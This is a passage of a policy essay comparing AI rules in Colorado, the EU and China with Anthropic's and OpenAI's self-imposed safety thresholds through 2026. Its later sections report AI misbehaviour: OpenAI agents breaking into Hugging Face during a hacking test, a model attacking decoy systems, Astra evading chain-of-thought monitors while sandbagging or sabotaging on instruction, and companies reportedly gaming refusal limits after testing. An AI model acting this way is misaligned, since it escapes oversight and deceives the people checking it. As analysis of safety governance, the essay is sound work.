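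Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes in the regular session or in a special session Polis called, and only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that named Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to have the Act declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

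Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the Act while the legislature was replacing it. On 14 May Polis signed a new law that removed the duty of reasonable care before it had applied to anyone.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a company to tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. People can correct factual errors in their data, but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

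This law will be harder for employers to avoid than New York's. It covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer cannot escape it just by giving another factor equal weight. But the legislature dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A rejected applicant will learn that a program influenced the decision, but an explanation of one decision cannot show whether the program rejects one group more often than another. The legislature revised the law openly, but did so before anyone could find out whether the original duty would have reduced discrimination.

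Companies and consumer groups were still arguing over the details in late 2026. The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January. He published a draft on 6 October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement would not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules are published. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations together asked for stronger rules.

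## Error-free data and true answers: draft AI rules in the EU and China

A hiring program that learns from records of past decisions can repeat the mistakes in them. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to address this by regulating the data. Its draft AI Act required data to be "free of errors and complete" if it was used for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or act as safety parts in machines. Two years later China's internet regulator proposed that everything a chatbot wrote should be true and accurate.

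No company could have fully met the EU's draft demand for error-free data or China's for true answers, and both governments softened the wording before the rules took effect. They then had to decide how much was enough to comply. China published pass marks within eight months of adopting its rules. The EU is still waiting for most of its technical standards and has postponed the requirements.

### Free of errors

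Article 10(3) of the Commission's draft required the data that developers use to train, tune and test a system to be free of errors. For any large collection, developers could not meet this requirement with present techniques, and nobody could verify that they had. If a developer has specialists recheck 1,000 of a million labelled X-rays and they find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 under the 3/n rule, or 3,000 wrong labels in the whole collection. Rechecking every image would not settle the matter, because radiologists disagree about some of them. The draft's preamble, which was not binding, set a milder standard of data sufficiently free of errors for the system's purpose.

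The Commission apparently never meant the requirement for error-free data literally. In October 2021, one government reported in comments to the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate laws, that the Commission had said error-free data was not the objective. The government called such data "impossible to attain" and asked for a clearer article. It suggested requiring accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, given the state of the art. It also worried that small companies could not tell when they had complied.

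France took over the Council's presidency in January 2022 and circulated a new draft within two weeks. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete", and explained that data sets can never be completely free of errors. According to Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament also changed the requirement in its June 2023 version, asking for data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible.

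The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 uses the French phrase. Data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", given the system's purpose. The explanation for this revision was in a note for national governments, but the revision itself was open, since anyone could compare the Commission's proposal with the final law.

Parliament's wording would have been easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask a company how it vetted its data and check the records. The adopted phrase leaves more room for argument. Article 10(3) does not mention cost, which limits what British employers must do under ALARP, so a strict inspector could insist on any correction that is possible. A company could answer that the Act tells it to take account of the state of the art, which presumably includes what careful developers normally do.

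The French presidency saw similar problems elsewhere in the draft. It noted that some requirements could conflict, such as accuracy with robustness or privacy with fairness, and asked companies to find "an appropriate balance". The Commission had also wanted the people who oversee a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limits, but under the final Act they must understand these properly.

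The unqualified requirement still appears on the European Commission's help site for companies. The site's *Article 10* page prints the adopted text below a summary that says data sets must be "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, but a small company that read only the summary would misunderstand its duty.

Better data could expose avoidable bias, but it would not by itself make a system fair, since the fairness theorems hold even for perfect records. Auditors in New York often lacked information about applicants' race or sex. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act is a practical improvement. It lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

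### Waiting for the standards

The softer wording did not specify how many errors were too many. The EU left such details to technical standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. A company does not have to follow the standards, but if it does, the authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without the standards, it has to interpret the Act itself, and inspectors may disagree with its interpretation.

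The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers how a company organises its quality management. The rest were still in development.

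Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to its preamble, the reasons were the late standards and guidance, member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies, and the excessive rise in costs that starting on time would have caused.

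The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan, but the duties may again fall due before the standards exist. These were the main dates in force in December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
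| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act outside the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for systems meant for public authorities that were already in use |

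Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that the EU had only gained time. She is right that the main demands survived, and the Omnibus left Article 10(3) unchanged. But the demand for perfection had been dropped from that article two years earlier, so the draft's impossible requirement cannot have caused the delay. Companies were waiting for others to finish the standards. They could have complied without them, but at greater expense and with less certainty.

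While the rule is stalled, the products stay in use and people remain exposed to their risks, as workers did while OSHA's limits on chemicals were delayed. An employer in the EU can keep using a hiring program trained on bad records, subject to other laws on discrimination and privacy.

The Omnibus also favours old products, as the pesticide rules did. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose this protection in 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then put off improvements that might count as significant.

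Legislators wrote the new ban on sexual images more carefully. A developer whose system was not built to make such images breaks the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, and developers should respond when users find a way around them. A court can apply that test even when someone has misused the system. A ban on any system that could produce such an image would have covered most image generators.

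### True and accurate

China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. They required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to guarantee the same of their training data, much as the Commission had demanded error-free data. If a system produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain the model so that it would not do so again.

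A language model produces likely continuations of text and can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Developers can make false statements rarer, but in 2023 none could prevent them entirely, and no test could cover every question users might ask. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots.

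The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Providers now had to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness of their training data. The final measures also dropped the three-month deadline and exempted companies and researchers that do not offer their systems to the Chinese public.

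The political demands stayed, so services must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. These prohibitions still include no tolerance for mistakes. A chatbot that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before release. In practice this is a deployment gate, because officials can refuse the filing.

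### Pass marks

In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that set out what companies should include in the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates socialist values or is otherwise prohibited, including violence and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. An item passes if it contains none of the 31 risks.

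| What the company checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

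A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over this scheme and its main thresholds in November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

A model that refused everything would score 100 percent on the fourth test in the table but fail the fifth, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot useless. The fifth test includes harmless questions about subjects that a nervous developer might block, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It limits refusals of harmless questions, which a rule that only prohibited harmful answers would encourage.

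The samples are too small to distinguish a good model from one that falls slightly short. Suppose a model would refuse 93 percent of the questions it should refuse, two points below the pass mark. In a random sample of 300 from a large question bank, it would still reach 95 percent about one time in ten. If the company drew five such samples, it would have roughly a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The standard lets companies carry out the assessment themselves, although officials also run their own tests.

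The committee made the assessment measurable largely by replacing truth with other criteria. Inaccuracy counts as a risk only in services with high safety needs, such as medical information or automatic control, and only when an answer seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream opinion. False information also counts if it is harmful enough for the law to prohibit it. An ordinary chatbot can therefore pass even if it gives the wrong year for a battle.

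### What companies did with the numbers

Chinese companies released chatbots despite the gate. The first group of services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them in that year, though the April draft, read literally, would have allowed none.

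Approval could still be slow. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. Officials therefore still had discretion despite the published pass marks, and a company could meet those marks in its own tests without knowing what else officials wanted.

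Companies prepare for the test by writing their own question banks to the standard's categories, and consultancies sell ready-made banks and keyword lists. Some of this is real safety work, because a company that has to test 2,000 risky questions will find failures it might otherwise have missed, including discriminatory answers and leaks of personal information. But training a model on questions like those in the bank will improve its score more than its behaviour elsewhere. The approval figures count only services that passed, so they cannot show how much of the preparation is safety work and how much is training to the test.

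The limit on refusals seems to have worked better during the test than after it. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to respond while officials are testing them, but that nobody is watching once they go live. The developer said some companies had blocked all questions about President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, those companies were gaming the limit. The account fits the incentives, because a forbidden answer can bring punishment at any time, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user.

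In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI, tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 1,360 prompts on politically sensitive subjects. R1 refused about 85 percent of them, and Promptfoo found the refusals easy to get around. This does not show that R1 broke the 5 percent limit, because the limit covers only questions that a model is supposed to answer, and Promptfoo had chosen subjects that the Chinese government restricts. Officials probably wanted many of these refusals.

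### Two different problems

People who call the Chinese draft impossible often confuse a technical problem with a political one. No one, in China or elsewhere, knew how to prevent a model from ever stating a falsehood, and a democratic government that wrote the same rule would have had the same problem. Getting a model to avoid a known list of subjects most of the time is much easier. A filter that looks for names and dates will catch much of the forbidden material, and the 95 percent pass mark allows for what it misses.

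The two aims can also conflict. Historians have documented the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 at length, so a chatbot can easily describe it accurately, but a Chinese provider that let it do so would risk punishment. On such subjects the rules make answers less true, and technical improvements cannot fix that. A model that scores higher on these questions is more obedient, but not necessarily safer.

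The testing method can be useful without the political content. A European standard for hiring data could set a maximum error rate and require a company to recheck a random sample of records drawn by an outsider. If the limit were 2 percent and the recheck found 10 errors in 1,000 records, the company would pass with some confidence, since the upper end of the 95 percent interval is about 1.8 percent. Such a test would miss errors that the checkers shared with the people who made the records, but the company and the regulator would both know in advance what was needed to pass.

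## AI companies' own rules: promises to stop at a threshold

Chinese companies test their own chatbots against pass marks set by a national committee. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, set their own. Each promised that if a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, could help cause a catastrophe, the company would not go ahead without stronger safeguards. By 2026 both were building models close to thresholds that might have required them to stop. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened its safeguards and released its model less than a month after saying it might have crossed a threshold.

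### Anthropic's if-then rule

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from any company. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had expected that one company might be unable to achieve some of these safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

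Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the policy always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The wider clause made the promise depend on what other companies did, although many people still took the promise to be absolute.

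### What ASL-3 achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. One half of it, the deployment standard, is mainly meant to keep people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic blocks dangerous content with classifiers, which are programs that scan what users type and what the model writes.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and led its 2026 rewrite, believes the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without it. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy called for such resistance. Engineers then had to fit them into Anthropic's products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same checks. Anthropic also published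 a report on its safeguards, and employees who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky helped design the policy he is judging, but he is specific about how it changed people's work, and he doubts whether the result was worth all the effort. It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers, but they may have been following Anthropic's example, or any careful company might have built them.

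The standard was achievable partly because it did not require perfection. Under the current wording, a developer needs a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". A single jailbreak therefore does not count as failure, although it did in the 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

The other half of ASL-3 is about preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees disagreed about what this required. Some thought that even a skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought the standard covered only outsiders and less capable insiders. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated ones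 working for a state.

Anthropic published this change and said that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That reason is plausible, but a company that narrows a standard just as it declares that it has met it will look as if it is fitting the standard to the result. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was never realistic in the time available. He also worries that Anthropic drew effort away from routine security by concentrating on a few impressive measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network.

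### Why the next level seemed out of reach

People at Anthropic generally understood the higher levels to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. To show how hard this would be, Anthropic quoted a RAND report on securing model weights. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it.

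The next step, however, was the old ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic's new recommendations for the whole industry also refer to SL4, even for the most capable models. RAND's verdict on SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible. Karnofsky's argument about the next level concerned how soon it would be needed and what Anthropic would have to give up to meet it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect them from states by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

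The original policy already called for Anthropic to wait in this situation, and the company could have complied by stopping. But it could not both meet the standard and keep up with its competitors, and it believed that falling behind would make the world less safe.

Anthropic also had trouble telling whether a model had reached a threshold. By early 2026, Claude passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions well may not enable a novice to make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available before the trial ended. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the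 risk was high.

The same problem arose with AI that does AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

When evidence neither shows danger nor rules it out, a company can reasonably apply safeguards that are not too burdensome, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. A pause of several years is much harder to justify on such evidence, and governments and other companies would be unlikely to join it.

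### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy had committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not other companies did the same. In the new one, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

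The biggest loss was the general commitment to stop. Anthropic also abandoned its plan for a series of increasingly strict ASLs, and moved SL4 security into its recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for research, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even for a model that crosses it, Anthropic recommends that the industry produce a full argument for safety but does not promise to produce one itself.

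Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also still has a senior official responsible for the policy and a channel for employees to report violations anonymously.

The two main additions were the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, such as research projects on extreme levels of security, and finding more jailbreaks internally than the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme find combined. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and cover all the company's public models, plus any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In them, Anthropic must estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous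 anyway, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are doing in private, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information.

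Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. On 2 April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and reported that it had met two Roadmap goals, including launching the security projects. On 29 April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. On 26 May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. These changes strengthened oversight somewhat but did not restore the commitment to stop.

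### Karnofsky's argument for reachable targets

Karnofsky argued that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Employees working towards jailbreak resistance under ASL-3 could see what they had to do. When they tried to plan for ASL-4, they could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. He thought it was a mistake to base the original policy on what would make the risk low without considering what a company could actually do.

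He also thought that unreachable targets put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic's rules would require it to slow down or stop. That could badly damage the company and, in his view, do little good for the public. Everyone involved therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the model fell just short, or that the planned safeguards would be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but said he had felt the pressure.

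Boeing's engineers had a similar incentive with the 737 MAX, because a lower hazard rating required less proof. The argument also helps explain why ambiguous tests and severe penalties are a bad combination. When the evidence could support either conclusion, people can choose the less burdensome one without lying.

However, the same pressure exists at any gate that matters. IDx faced it with its eye software, and let an outside company hold the trial results while the FDA made the decision. Removing the penalty also makes an honest assessment easier, but it makes the assessment less useful. A Risk Report can now conclude that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic can release the model anyway as long as it explains why. Karnofsky wants outside review but considers it experimental, because few organisations have the expertise and independence to do it.

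He also had a separate reason for opposing a commitment to pause alone. He thought Anthropic would probably lose confidence in a model's safety long before it could convince anyone else that the model was dangerous. If it paused at that point, he expected governments to see a false alarm and competitors to see an opportunity. He could imagine situations where a pause would be right, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance. He predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and saw little value in pretending otherwise.

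### Trust, self-grading and imitation

Some people lost trust in Anthropic because of the change. Williams and Freund point out that the company had let them believe the promise to pause was binding. Its new commitments are less convincing as a result. The two researchers add that the old promise meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more harm to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report is unlikely to get the same attention.

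Anthropic also sets the goals in its Roadmap, judges whether it has met them, and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The February policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions apply. The Trust can now request reviews, which helps, but an outsider still cannot require one.

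The third worry is that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Eleven had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026. But Anthropic also promises in the policy that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a serious effort to match it.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, kept it but used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow. They had never thought a pause was likely, so its removal worried them less than others. They still wanted more from Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, board approval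 before it released very capable models, and a stronger campaign for regulation. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Anthropic made the February rewrite openly, publishing both versions and its reasons. The timing is awkward, because only two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out AI R&D-4, and the rewrite removed the duty that crossing that threshold would have triggered. But Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so Anthropic did not improvise it to get one model released. Anthropic also had not declared any model over a threshold for which it lacked the required safeguards.

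Anthropic's future conduct will be better evidence than its stated motives. If it acknowledges dangerous capabilities earlier and outside reviewers agree with its assessments, that would support Karnofsky's claim that the old penalties distorted judgement. If it reports high risks and keeps releasing models on schedule, the critics will have been right about what was lost by dropping the promise to pause. The company's internal records from 2025 could also show whether assessors changed their conclusions when they realised what a threshold would require.

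### OpenAI's Critical level, in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its own gate, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic. It graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including hacking and weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two grades. The table compares the rules for a model with critical hacking ability.

| | 2023 text | 2025 text |
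|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, without human help | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same kinds of attack |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
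| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The 2025 version made the threshold easier to reach, and easier to test because testers can check whether a model breaks into many well-protected systems. Nobody could check whether a model was able to break into all software, so OpenAI could always have argued that a model fell short of that part of the 2023 definition.

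But the consequences became vaguer. In 2023 OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and the scores with safeguards would help determine whether work could continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, summarised the old Critical level in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* as "do not train further". Under the 2025 text, an internal group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. One critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" meant almost nothing because it would fit any level of danger, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

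OpenAI also added an escape clause in 2025 that allowed it to relax its requirements if another company released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the other company, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

OpenAI's gate had the opposite weakness from Anthropic's. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models, so it had none that could prove impossible to meet, but it might later write one to fit whatever safeguards it had when the first such model arrived. The 2025 text reduced that risk somewhat, because OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

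### Astra in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restricted much of its research computing while it improved security. Test results from Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in, soon caused concern as well.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
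| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* in August 2026, a day after the company reached its conclusion. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

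The evidence that Astra was dangerous is strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer underneath.

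OpenAI then had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. For misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This cut the share that got through by almost four-fifths, to 8.5 percent. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would still be a weak barrier against a determined attacker. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse.

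To see whether Astra would break the rules on its own, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with decoy systems it could attack instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. By the 3/n rule, the strength of Astra's result as evidence depends on the number of tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

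OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol. The monitors did not detect Astra deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes evaded them when carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI emphasised that testers had instructed the model to do both, and that it broke fewer rules than Sol overall. But the monitors exist for cases in which training has failed, so their weaknesses matter most when a model is trying to hide something.

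At first OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme. Ordinary users could use the rest of the model, but OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Whether OpenAI's gate worked

OpenAI delayed its most important product by some weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. It acted when it could not rule out danger, without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that it had not previously monitored all the training runs in which models could use tools. The company might otherwise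 have put off this safety work, which suggests that something pushed it to act.

It is less clear that the framework was responsible. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, and OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. But in September an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time over safety. OpenAI's account also links the two-week training pause to the break-in. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it would have had good reason to stop and tighten security even without a framework.

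OpenAI also did not fully halt Astra's development, as a literal reading of the 2025 text would require for a Critical model. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security controls. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run by the time it formally designated the model as Critical. In the same post as the designation, it set out what safeguards a Critical model needed and declared that Astra's were good enough. It had not updated the framework as it had expected to, and on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

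That sequence has two possible explanations, which would look the same from outside. OpenAI may have acted early, spent the following weeks building safeguards, and announced its conclusions when it had finished. Or it may have waited to apply the label until it was ready to release the model, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. The public record contains no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI gamed the assessment.

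The dates of OpenAI's internal documents could help show whether the gate could have stopped Astra. It could have if, before seeing the results, staff wrote down what the safeguards had to achieve and named a result that would block the release, but not if they chose the standard afterwards. Independent tests would show whether the safeguards work, and so would comparing the number of real attacks in which criminals used Astra with the number for other models. A count of blocked requests would not, because it leaves out attackers nobody noticed.

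OpenAI's delay is at most a partial exception to Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The delay lasted weeks and had another plausible cause. It does show that a leading company can briefly pause some of its training without falling behind, but not that it could survive the pause of several years that Karnofsky had feared. It is also weak evidence against the fear that other companies would respond to Anthropic's revision by weakening their own practices.

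OpenAI has since proposed stricter requirements for itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It said it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

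## The Fable 5 order: a model withdrawn over one jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself that Claude Fable 5 was safe enough to release, as OpenAI did with Astra in September, but the US government overruled Anthropic within four days. Officials acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. Anthropic objected that no company can build a model without jailbreaks, so a rule against them would stop all new releases. The government never published the standard it applied, so the best evidence of it is what officials said at the time and what they later accepted.

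### From the executive order to the withdrawal

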